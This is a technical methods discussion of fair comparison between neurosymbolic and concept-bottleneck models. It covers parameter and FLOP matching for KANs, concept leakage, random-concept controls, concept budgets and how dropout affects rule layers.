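A rule layer adds to a model's depth if depth means the number of computation steps, but not if it means the number of trainable layers. A black box without the rules must do the same work in its learned layers. In single-digit addition, the rules add one round of multiplication and one of addition. In column-by-column addition, the number of added steps grows with the length of the numbers.

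It is safest to report trainable layers and rule steps separately, and to give the black box extra learned layers in place of the rules. If these layers close the performance gap, the rules may have helped mainly by adding steps. If the gap remains, the content of the rules is a more likely explanation.

### Keeping one encoder and changing what follows

Replacing DeepProbLog's rules with a linear layer, as in the audit, tests the rules more directly. The comparison below also includes two other learned layers, and each version starts with the same 218,356 parameters.

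| What follows the 20 outputs | Calculation | Added parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition rules | None | 0 | 218,356 |
| Linear layer to the 19 sums | (20 + 1) × 19 | 399 | 218,755 |
| Layer on all digit pairs | (100 + 1) × 19 | 1,919 | 220,275 |
| Perceptron with 64 hidden units | (20 + 1) × 64 + (64 + 1) × 19 | 2,579 | 220,935 |

The largest version has only 1.2% more parameters than the smallest, and no learned layer adds more than 5,000 FLOPs. Size therefore cannot plausibly explain a large difference in accuracy.

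Comparing the rules with the linear layer tests them against the usual prediction layer of a concept-bottleneck model.

The layer on all digit pairs isolates the effect of knowing the addition table. It receives the same 100 products of a left-digit probability and a right-digit probability that the rules use. If, for each sum, it gave a weight of 1 to the pairs that produce that sum and 0 to the rest, it would reproduce DeepProbLog's formula exactly. But it must learn which pairs belong to which sum. If the rules still perform better, their advantage probably comes from having the table in advance.

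The perceptron has neither the products nor the table. If it does as well as the rules, a general-purpose layer can learn this task from the data. If it fails and the pair layer succeeds, the multiplication step probably matters more than the table.

Ordinary digit addition suits this experiment better than MNAdd-EvenOdd, whose training pairs contain only three of the 19 sums.

### How the matching rule decided the winner for KANs

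Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) show how much a conclusion can depend on the matching rule. A KAN replaces the single weight on each connection of an MLP with an adjustable curve, often a spline made of short polynomial pieces. Liu and colleagues, who invented KANs, promoted them in 2024 as more interpretable, partly because people can plot the curves. KANs are outside the three families compared here, but they raise the same question of how to match an interpretable model with an ordinary network.

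*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) gives formulas for the number of parameters and FLOPs in a KAN layer. In a common setting, with five intervals per curve and cubic pieces, each connection has 11 parameters and takes 262 FLOPs, compared with one parameter and two FLOPs in a dense layer. A KAN with the same depth and width as a dense network therefore has about 11 times as many parameters, and one with the same number of parameters needs about 12 times as much computation.

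The next table combines their early results with two comparisons from 2026: the aerodynamic study by Jaraiz and colleagues, and *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* by Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues.

| What the researchers matched | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fitting eight formulas (Yu and colleagues) | KAN better on 7 |
| FLOPs | The same eight formulas | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |
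| Depth and width | Classifying nine datasets in table form (Toledo and colleagues) | KAN more accurate on 8 |
| Nothing, both at their tuned sizes | Air pressure on a wing section (Jaraiz and colleagues) | MLP slightly better |
| Parameters, approximately | The same wing section | KAN about equal or slightly better |

Yu and colleagues found that MLPs mostly outperformed KANs outside formula fitting. The MLP did better on all eight image datasets, both at equal parameters and at equal FLOPs. On CoLA, a text dataset, the KAN appeared better at equal parameters and the MLP at equal FLOPs. When the researchers gave the MLP spline activation functions, it equalled or beat the KAN on every formula, which suggests that the KAN's advantage in formula fitting came from its splines rather than the rest of its design.

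Toledo and colleagues gave the KAN and the MLP two hidden layers of 16 units each on the nine datasets in the table. By their counts, the KAN had about 16 times as many parameters as the MLP, although they describe the two designs as having equivalent parameter complexity. Only the MLP used dropout. On three further datasets, the KAN was narrower and had four to five times as many parameters as the MLP. It was more accurate than the MLP on only one of the three.

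On a dataset about job interviews, the KAN had 7,012 parameters and the MLP had 433. A wider MLP, with 78 units in each hidden layer, would have had 6,943 parameters and controlled for this difference in size. The MLP trained in 0.93 seconds and the KAN in 48, so there was time to try several sizes.

The two results from Jaraiz and colleagues are compatible. Their tuned MLP had a mean absolute error of 0.0085, compared with 0.0137 for their tuned KAN, but it had 105 times as many parameters (725,249 against 6,875). A user who wants the lowest error would choose the MLP, while one with little memory might prefer the KAN. The comparison at similar size uses the validation data that the researchers used to choose the KAN's settings, so it may overstate the KAN's performance.

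### Equal parameters, unequal computation

*A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues, 2024) matched a KAN with about 813,000 parameters to an MLP with about 818,000. The reported computation was 52.9 million FLOPs for the KAN and 1.63 million for the MLP, a 32-fold difference between networks within 1% of each other in parameter count.

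The KAN's FLOP count is uncertain. Cacciatore and colleagues took it from the formula of Yu and colleagues, but that formula as printed gives about 26.6 million, still 16 times the MLP's figure. A standard counting tool reported only 101,600 multiply-accumulates, one per connection, so it probably left out the computation of the curves. FLOP counts for unusual layers, including logic layers, therefore need to be checked by hand.

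The parameter count is also in dispute. Cacciatore and colleagues argue that Yu and colleagues missed three parameters per connection in PyKAN, the original KAN software. At the setting above, each connection would then have 14 parameters instead of 11. Four of the 14 belong to an optional part that users can switch off, so the right number depends on which parameters the experiment trains.

For their main test, Cacciatore and colleagues used slightly larger networks, with about 914,000 parameters each. The models learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then had to recognise all ten. An MLP reached 40% accuracy. A KAN reached 52% when implemented in EfficientKAN, a faster program, but 28% in PyKAN. The two KANs had the same layers and number of parameters, yet their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points, twice the gap between the better KAN and the MLP. Each score is the best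 of 200 training configurations. The PyKAN version lacked its usual regularisation, which may have lowered its score.

Even under a single matching rule, the better model can change with size, so testing at only one size can mislead. Qiu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs on a set of mathematical functions, first with about 25 parameters and then with about 700. Of the 15 functions in their results table, the MLP had the lower error on 11 at the small size, while the KAN had the lower error on 10 at the large size. The large KAN's extra parameters went mainly into a much finer grid, which allowed more detailed curves.

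### Comparisons with large language models

Matching parameters is usually impossible when one of the models is a commercial large language model (LLM), because developers often don't publish its size. Even if they did, matching it wouldn't make the comparison fair, since the LLM was trained on far more data and has to handle many other tasks.

*Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) compared its small models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview on simplifying formulas in logic, arithmetic, algebra and list processing. The paper's system repeatedly selects part of a formula, solves it and puts the result back. It beat GPT-4o and matched or beat o1-preview.

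This shows that a small, specialised system could compete with the general-purpose models of 2024 on these tasks. It can't show that the design uses parameters more efficiently, and much stronger LLMs have since replaced both. The system is also neurosymbolic in a different sense from the models in this comparison. Its three parts are all neural networks, arranged to imitate a symbolic algorithm, with no explicit rules. The Neural Data Router, a small Transformer also tested, is a closer match in size and purpose.

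Running the same LLM with and without rules, as Stein and colleagues did with Gemini 2.0 Flash, avoids differences in model size. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. The agent first explores and records the facts it needs, such as which object is in which cupboard. An LLM then writes a plan. Constraints can block actions that are impossible in the current situation, and a search can compare different plans. All versions in the next table used the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B and the same recorded facts. The figures are success rates in per cent.

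| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| LLM with extended reasoning in words | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| LLM with constraints | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| LLM with search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| LLM with constraints and search | 99.0 | 95.5 |

On VirtualHome, adding either constraints or search was enough. On ALFWorld, which has longer plans and more objects to tell apart, constraints alone added 17 points and search alone added 14. Together they added 80, so testing each one separately would have greatly underestimated their combined effect.

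The versions still differ in how much they compute and in the knowledge they receive. The search, for instance, scores plans with a standard planning heuristic. The main experiment also has no classical planner that uses the same facts without an LLM, so it's unclear how much the LLM contributes to the planning.

Albinhassan and colleagues counted the tokens, or units of text, that the LLM generated under each method. Constraints and search together used up to four times fewer tokens than extended reasoning. This count leaves out the planning heuristic's computation, which a measurement of time or energy would include.

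### Measuring energy

Energy is useful for comparing neural and symbolic parts because it includes work that parameters and FLOPs can miss. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) measured energy use for robots solving a block version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It compared a neurosymbolic system with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95% of trials and the better of two π0 versions in 34%. With four blocks, which neither system had practised, the rates were 78% and 0%.

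Fine-tuning π0 used nearly 100 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that fine-tuning π0 took more than a day and a half, while training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes. The researchers used the same computer for both systems and recorded the power drawn by its processor and graphics card, including when idle.

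The 100-fold difference in training energy reflects these two training procedures more than the two model families. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for a fixed 30,000 steps with default settings, and fewer steps might have given the same success for less energy. π0 also learned from 300 demonstrations, while the neurosymbolic system learned from 50 shorter ones with human labels linking the states. However, including π0's original pretraining, which users share across many tasks, would widen the gap.

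*SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by running the same VLAs with and without a motion planner. The planner moves the robot's arm through empty space, and the VLA takes over for grasping and placing. Adding the planner cut the computer's energy use by up to about 52%, with the same success rate. The planner uses geometry instead of logical rules, so we can't infer from this result how much energy rules would save, but researchers could use the same design to measure it.

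### Testing several sizes

Since the result can depend on size, researchers should plot accuracy at several sizes instead of choosing one matched pair. For digit addition, they can vary the number of filters in DeepProbLog's perception network and test every prediction layer at each size.

| Filters in the three convolutions | Encoder parameters | Encoder FLOPs | Parameters the 64-unit perceptron adds |
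|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 32 | 23,884 | 0.9 million | 10.8% |
| 16, 32, 64 | 68,228 | 3.2 million | 3.8% |
| 32, 64, 128 | 218,356 | 12.4 million | 1.2% |
| 64, 128, 256 | 764,372 | 48.7 million | 0.3% |

Four sizes and four prediction layers make 16 designs, all small enough to train several times. The perceptron adds almost 11% to the total at the smallest size, so a fair test at that size should also include the rules with a slightly larger encoder.

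This sweep changes only the width. A second sweep should vary the depth, because the best shape may differ between families. Yu and colleagues trained networks of many shapes and plotted the best score at each parameter or FLOP count, which lets each family use the shape that suits it. However, they used the best test score reached during training, which inflates all the results somewhat. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this.

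Researchers should plot the same results against parameters and, separately, against FLOPs or measured time. If one family leads at every size on both plots, the choice of matching rule hardly matters. If the curves cross, the paper should report where. If the black-box model catches up with the neurosymbolic model at larger sizes, the symbolic rules may be compensating for a small network, which would still be useful to someone with limited hardware.

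The household agents' results show why the range of sizes matters. The table gives success rates in per cent for the full agent and for the same models choosing each action directly from images.

| Model size | VirtualHome, full agent | VirtualHome, direct | ALFWorld, full agent | ALFWorld, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 94.5 | 5.5 | 90.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 billion | 99.5 | 10.0 | 97.8 | 6.0 |
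| 27 billion | 99.0 | 62.5 | 95.5 | 26.9 |

On VirtualHome, the full agent leads the direct version by 89 points with the smallest model and by 36.5 with the largest. The direct version improves by more than 50 points between the two largest models and shows no sign of levelling off. Larger models might therefore narrow the gap further, but testing this would require at least one more model size.

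## Sizing the bottleneck and the layer after it

A researcher can make a concept-bottleneck model lose to a neurosymbolic one by giving it a prediction layer too simple for the task, or make it win by letting its concepts carry more information than their names suggest. Neither choice changes the parameter count much, so matching the models' sizes does not prevent either problem.

### What a linear layer can compute

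Suppose a perception network reads two digits perfectly, and the task is to decide whether their sum is odd. The concepts are one-hot, which means that exactly one of the ten concepts for each position is active. A linear layer adds a weight u for the left digit a, a weight v for the right digit b, and an offset t:

S(a, b) = u_a + v_b + t

It answers "odd" if S is positive and "even" if S is negative. (If the layer has separate scores for odd and even, S is the difference between them.) The digits 0 and 1 alone impose four conditions:

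- u₀ + v₀ + t < 0, because 0 + 0 is even
- u₁ + v₁ + t < 0, because 1 + 1 is even
- u₀ + v₁ + t > 0, because 0 + 1 is odd
- u₁ + v₀ + t > 0, because 1 + 0 is odd

Adding the two "even" conditions gives u₀ + u₁ + v₀ + v₁ + 2t < 0. Adding the two "odd" conditions gives u₀ + u₁ + v₀ + v₁ + 2t > 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

The same contradiction arises for 2 and 3, for 4 and 5, and so on. Grouping the digits this way divides the 100 possible pairs into 25 blocks of four. The layer gets at least one pair wrong in each block, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% if all pairs are equally common. It reaches that limit by answering "even" only when both digits are even. A model with the correct rule would score 100% on the same digits, and the 25-point gap would come entirely from the choice of layer.

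Retraining the perception network cannot help if the network processes each digit separately. The proof assumes only that the layer adds a contribution from the left image to one from the right, which is true whatever the network outputs. A network that takes both digits as input together can avoid the limit by computing the parity itself and encoding it in one of the digit concepts. The answers would then be right, but that concept would no longer mean what its name suggests.

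The proof also covers any test of whether two objects match, such as "both shapes have the same colour". It is therefore relevant to the Kand-Logic score of rsbench's CBM, which has a linear layer.

A linear layer can, however, predict the sum itself, using the score given earlier for each candidate sum s. Rewriting that score shows why it works:

2s(a + b) − s² = (a + b)² − (a + b − s)²

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when s = a + b and lowers the score otherwise, so the correct sum always scores highest. For the digits 1 and 2, the candidates 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. With 19 scores, each sum can score highest on its own diagonal strip of the addition table. A linear layer with two answers has only one dividing line, so it can't separate odd sums from even ones, which alternate across the table.

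This score works less well when the network's prediction for a digit is uncertain. If the network gives the left digit equal chances of being a 1 or a 7, and gives the right digit a probability of one of being a 2, the layer in effect averages the left digit to 4 and outputs 6. The addition rule would give 3 and 9 a probability of one half each.

### Layers that learn the rule from digit pairs

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) judged a linear layer too weak for both addition and parity. They instead used a layer with a weight for each combination of two digits, which, like the pair layer described earlier, can represent any table of 100 answers. A linear layer is too weak for parity, but suitable weights exist for addition, although training may not find them without concept labels.

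The CBM received no concept labels, so none of its ten outputs was assigned to a particular digit in advance. To score the concepts, the researchers matched the outputs to the digits by correlation. They then used the same matching to feed the true digits into the layer after the bottleneck and test whether that layer had learned the right rule. Some versions also had an entropy term in the training objective that rewards using all ten outputs about equally often. The table gives mean F1 scores over five runs.

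| Model | Addition: answers | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | Given |
| CBM with entropy term | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| CBM without entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
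| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Deep Symbolic Learning learns the concepts and a truth table together. SENN, a self-explaining neural network, uses a second network to set the prediction layer's weights for each input.

On addition, the CBM with the entropy term matches DeepProbLog without being given the rule. Removing the term leaves the answer score at 0.98 but lowers the concept score by 0.25 and the rule score by 0.63. The perception network and the layer can still give correct answers because they were trained together and their errors cancel out. Comparing only answer scores would therefore show a tie with or without the term, while comparing concept scores would show a tie with the term and a clear win for DeepProbLog without it.

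On parity, every model answers well, but none has good concepts. The answer depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, so a network can send all even digits to one output and all odd digits to another. It would then correctly identify at most two of the ten digits, for an accuracy of 20%. Those two digits would each have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.33 each and an average of 0.07 over all ten digits. Deep Symbolic Learning scored 0.20 on accuracy and 0.07 on average F1. A pair layer behind such a network uses only four of its 100 cells, and the other 96 can hold any value. This probably explains why the learned rules score about 0.5, no better than guessing.

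DeepProbLog's concept score is also low, even though it has the rule, so the task itself is part of the problem. SENN's concepts score higher than DeepProbLog's here. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute SENN's resistance to merging digits to its more powerful prediction layer.

Learning the layer also adds shortcuts. A parity task restricted to a few small digits has 63 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 111,000 when the model has to learn it. Most of the extra ones differ only in table cells that the model never uses. Without those duplicates, the count is about 127, roughly double the count when the rule is given. The unused cells still matter if new data require the model to use them.

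In another experiment, the researchers withheld every pair with an even digit on the left and an odd digit on the right. This removes one of the four conditions in the proof, so a linear layer can now fit the training data. But for any linear layer that fits, S(0,1) = S(0,0) + S(1,1) − S(1,0), which must be negative, so the layer predicts "even" for 0 and 1. The same argument applies to every withheld pair, so the layer gets them all wrong. With the pair layer, which can represent the correct table, the CBM still scored only 0.01 on the withheld pairs. It scored 0.40 with labels for all the digits, and reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the layer directly on the correct answers for digit pairs.

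### Soft concepts, hard concepts and leakage

A concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. Rounding it to 0 or 1 gives a hard concept. Soft values let the prediction layer account for uncertainty, but they can leak information about the answer.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how this happens with artificial data. Their simplest dataset consists of four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half, and knowing it gives no help with the answer. Suppose the concept network applies the usual S-shaped sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), to a point's height h. The cluster centres then have these values:

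| Cluster centre | Concept label | Correct answer | Soft concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The hard concept merges the four clusters in pairs, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing the answer, while the soft concept keeps them all apart. In the experiment, a classifier that looks up the three most similar training examples was right 49.5% of the time with hard concepts and 85.6% with soft ones. In a variant where every point had the concept label 0, it was right 47.4% of the time with hard concepts and 98.1% with soft ones.

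The prediction layer determines how much of this information a model can use. The correct answers alternate as the soft value rises, so a linear layer, which can only set one threshold, gets at most three of the four clusters right. A more expressive layer can get all four. Such a layer may therefore raise a CBM's accuracy by exploiting leakage as well as by expressing the rule.

The same thing happens with images. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", after removing all 3s and 4s from the data. Lockhart and colleagues report that this model was still right about 69% of the time, and that their own version scored 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

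Soft concepts can be the fairer choice, because uncertainty can be legitimate evidence. In another of the artificial datasets, one answer is correct exactly when the concept is ambiguous. Hard concepts gave 51.9% accuracy and soft ones 99.7%. One compromise is to leave dropout on at test time, run the concept network many times and average the rounded outputs. This scored 95.2% on the ambiguous data and stayed at chance on the four clusters.

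### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. In principle, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. The answer depends on the input only through the concept units, as Koh and colleagues' definition requires, but this does not limit how much information passes through them.

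Their remedy adds a penalty to training. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the unit towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which discourages differences such as the one between 0.12 and 0.27. To test it, the researchers left some relevant properties out of the concept list and measured the percentage of uncertainty about those properties that the concept units removed. The table gives this percentage and the answer accuracy, also in per cent.

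| Dataset | Leakage, black box | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, strict CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, strict CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The strict CBM is the version with the strongest penalty. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary CBM still answers almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls by about 70 to 75 points once the penalty blocks the leakage. The ordinary CBM would easily beat a model that used only the listed concepts, but its advantage would come from leakage, which undermines the case for calling it interpretable.

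The effects are much smaller on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the strongest penalty removed little of the extra information. Concept accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 or on the bird dataset, where it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%. Concept accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much extra information a model leaks.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the answer y beyond the true concepts c:

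I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the four-cluster example, the true concept leaves two equally likely answers, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the soft concept identifies the cluster, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is one bit.

To estimate it, researchers train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from both c and ĉ. They compare the classifiers' average negative log-probability for the correct answers on test data. The classifiers' probabilities must be well calibrated, because overconfidence distorts the estimate.

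The leakage estimate also depends on the type of classifier. Makonnen and colleagues varied the leakage in artificial data and checked whether the estimates changed with it. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, while a small neural network became less stable with noisy data. Some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be. Every model in a comparison therefore needs the same type of classifier and the same amount of data, and small differences between models mean little.

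This measure captures only information about the answer. The test by Almudévar and colleagues can also detect information irrelevant to the task, and ordinary CBMs retained some of that too. The formula also counts real uncertainty as leakage. In the dataset with ambiguous concepts, a soft value of 0.5 is accurate, yet it reveals the answer. Reporting accuracy with both soft and rounded concepts alongside the estimate helps readers judge how much the soft values contribute.

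### Why random concepts can match meaningful ones

Many recent CBMs compute their concepts with CLIP instead of learning them from labels. CLIP computes features, also called embeddings, for both phrases and images. The value of a concept such as "has wings" is the similarity between the phrase's embedding and the image's. A linear layer then computes the answer from these values.

With enough concepts, the choice of phrases hardly matters. Let z be an image embedding of 512 numbers and C a matrix with one row per phrase, so that the concept values are Cz. A black-box linear classifier computes Wz for some weights W. The layer after the CBM's bottleneck, with weights V, computes VCz, which equals Wz whenever VC = W. If C has 512 linearly independent rows, such a V exists for every W. Almost any 512 unrelated phrases therefore let the CBM copy any linear classifier on the embedding.

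Far fewer concepts are enough in practice. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built nonsense concepts by stringing together one to five random dictionary words. On CIFAR-10, a CBM reached 63.5% accuracy with 8 of these concepts, 89.8% with 64, and 92.6% with 512. A linear classifier on the embedding itself reached 94.6%.

Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with an equal number of concepts written by a language model for LaBo, an earlier CBM. They ran the same comparison on their own design, the Concept Flow Model, which arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point only a few concepts. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

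| Dataset | Concepts | CBM, random | CBM, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |

Meaningful concepts raise the CBM's accuracy over the random control by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.9 points on the bird dataset. The CBM's 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost no evidence that the concepts' meanings matter. Without the random control, readers could not tell these two cases apart.

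On every dataset, the tree gains more than the CBM when meaningful concepts replace random ones, which Wang and Paschke take as a sign that it leaks less. But with meaningful concepts the tree is hardly more accurate than the CBM, and most of its larger gain comes from its lower score with random ones. Any restriction that weakens a model on random concepts would increase its gain, so readers need to see both scores as well as the gain.

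The control's accuracy also varies with the phrases drawn. The CBM averaged 63.5% in one set of three runs with eight random concepts and 56.1% in another.

### Setting a concept budget

A model may use far fewer concepts than its list contains. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) in VLG-CBM (2024). Wang and Paschke describe it as the average number of concepts used to predict each class. In a linear layer, these are the concepts whose weights are not close to zero. Training can reduce NEC by penalising large weights.

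An older CBM called PCBM and the tree each used 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, but PCBM had an NEC of 57 and the tree had an NEC of 7. Wang and Paschke repeated the comparison with equal NECs, as VLG-CBM recommends.

| What was equal | PCBM | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 60 concepts in total | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| 5 effective concepts per class | 85.9% | 90.7% |
| 3 effective concepts per class | 84.4% | 90.6% |

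The models tie when matched on total concepts, but the tree leads by 4.8 and 6.2 points when matched on the number of effective concepts (NEC). NEC doesn't account for the information the tree gets from the training-image embeddings used to build its hierarchy. It also measures only how many concepts a reader has to consider, not leakage, and the four clusters show that even a single soft concept can leak.

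How small a budget can be depends partly on how researchers choose the concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a pool of 8,192 unnamed patterns that a sparse autoencoder found in a frozen vision network. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activity as a few active features at a time. AnyBottle adds patterns one at a time, picking the one that best explains where the CBM still disagrees with a black-box "teacher" trained on the same vision network. The next table compares this method with picking patterns at random. The gap is the CBM's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

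| Dataset | Selected concepts | Gap | Randomly picked concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On five of the six datasets, AnyBottle comes within two points of the black box with 166 concepts or fewer. Random picks from the pool do about as well on those five, but need 1.4 to 5.4 times as many concepts. On the skin lesion dataset, careful selection both shortens the list and makes the model much more accurate. A stricter control would give random selection the same number of concepts as AnyBottle, such as 34 on Imagenette. The pool also depends partly on the teacher, because the researchers fine-tuned the autoencoder to preserve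 the teacher's predictions. Without this step, Imagenette needed 81 concepts instead of 34.

A model usually needs more concepts if they are hard, meaning rounded to present or absent. On Imagenette, AnyBottle needed 90 hard concepts instead of 34 soft ones for about the same accuracy, and on the flowers dataset it needed 335 instead of 166. Giving a hard CBM and a soft CBM the same number of concepts therefore favours the soft one, which also has more opportunity to leak information.

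AnyBottle's final layer can work with only the first few concepts on its list, because training cuts the list off at random points. A single model can therefore be tested with any number of concepts. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. Plotting accuracy against the number of concepts is more useful than comparing models at one size, since the better model may change with the size.

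### What a richer layer costs in readability

A linear layer gives each concept one weight per answer, so a reader can see which concepts count for or against each answer. A pair layer gives weights to combinations of concepts. Its parity rule is still easy to read as a 10-by-10 table, but such tables quickly become too large to manage. In a task with up to four objects, each with 96 possible descriptions, Bortolotti and colleagues would have needed a table with about 86 million entries, so they split the layer into two simpler steps.

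The next table counts the parameters of three layers for digit parity and for identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

| Prediction layer | Digit parity | Bird species | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21 | 22,600 | The weight of each concept |
| Pairs of concepts | 101 | 1,243,400 | The weight of each combination |
| Perceptron with 64 hidden units | 1,409 | 20,232 | No weight that links a named concept directly to an answer |

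On the bird task, the perceptron has fewer parameters than the linear layer but is much harder to read, so parameter count is a poor guide to readability. A more expressive layer like the perceptron may still be worth using if people will correct the concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment.

### A procedure for comparing concept models

1. Train each prediction layer on the true concepts before connecting it to a perception network. If it can't fit the answers, either the layer is too weak or the concepts are incomplete. For digit parity, a linear layer would stop at 75% and a pair layer would reach 100%, which identifies the layer as the problem.
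2. Fix the concept budget before seeing any test results. Give all concept models the same number of concepts and the same type, soft or hard. Report the number of effective concepts as well, and if it differs widely, repeat the comparison with that number matched.
3. Run every CBM with a linear layer and with one richer layer, keeping the perception network unchanged. State how many weights a reader would have to inspect for one answer.
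4. For concepts based on phrases or on a pool of patterns, add a random control with the same budget and the same prediction layer. Draw at least ten random sets and report the spread. For concepts learned from labels, shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain.
5. Report accuracy with soft concepts, accuracy with rounded concepts, and estimated leakage side by side. Use one type of classifier for all the leakage estimates, and apply the same test to the neurosymbolic model, whose digit probabilities are soft concepts too.
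6. If the CBM's lead disappears when its concepts are rounded, check whether the soft values carried honest uncertainty or unrelated information before crediting the design. Averaging rounded predictions over several runs with dropout left on is an inexpensive way to do this.

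## Setting dropout, tuning effort and the number of runs

The way researchers train two models can favour one of them, even when both share a perception network and have suitable prediction layers. Settings that look neutral, such as using the same dropout rate for every model, can be unfair.

### Why one dropout rate is not one treatment

Dropout at a rate of 0.5 switches off each unit with a probability of one half at each training step. Most software doubles the remaining units to keep the layer's average output the same. If the next layer averages 128 units that all carry the same signal, about 64 stay on at each step, so the average barely changes. But if the layer has 20 concept units, ten for each digit, and the network predicts a 1 and a 2 with certainty, only two units are active, and both stay on only a quarter of the time.

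The noise also depends on the calculation that follows dropout. For n equally strong units and a dropout rate p, the standard deviation of their average is √(p / ((1 − p)n)) times its mean, and that of their product is √(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) times its mean.

| Calculation after dropout at a rate of 0.5 | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| Average of 128 redundant features | 9% |
| Average of 2 concept units | 71% |
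| Product of 2 concept units | 173% |
| Average of 8 concept units | 35% |
| Product of 8 concept units | 1,597% |

The product of two concept units is about 20 times as noisy as the average of 128 features. Making them equally noisy would require lowering the dropout rate on the concept units to about 0.4%. The gap is wider for adding two four-digit numbers, which involves eight digits, because averaging more units reduces the noise while multiplying more units increases it.

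A linear layer and a rule layer also respond differently to a missing unit. The linear scores given earlier are highest for the sum closest to the total a + b. With dropout, the total for the digits 1 and 2 becomes 6, 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 3, but no training step produces a total of 3, so the learned weights may not be the best ones once dropout is off.

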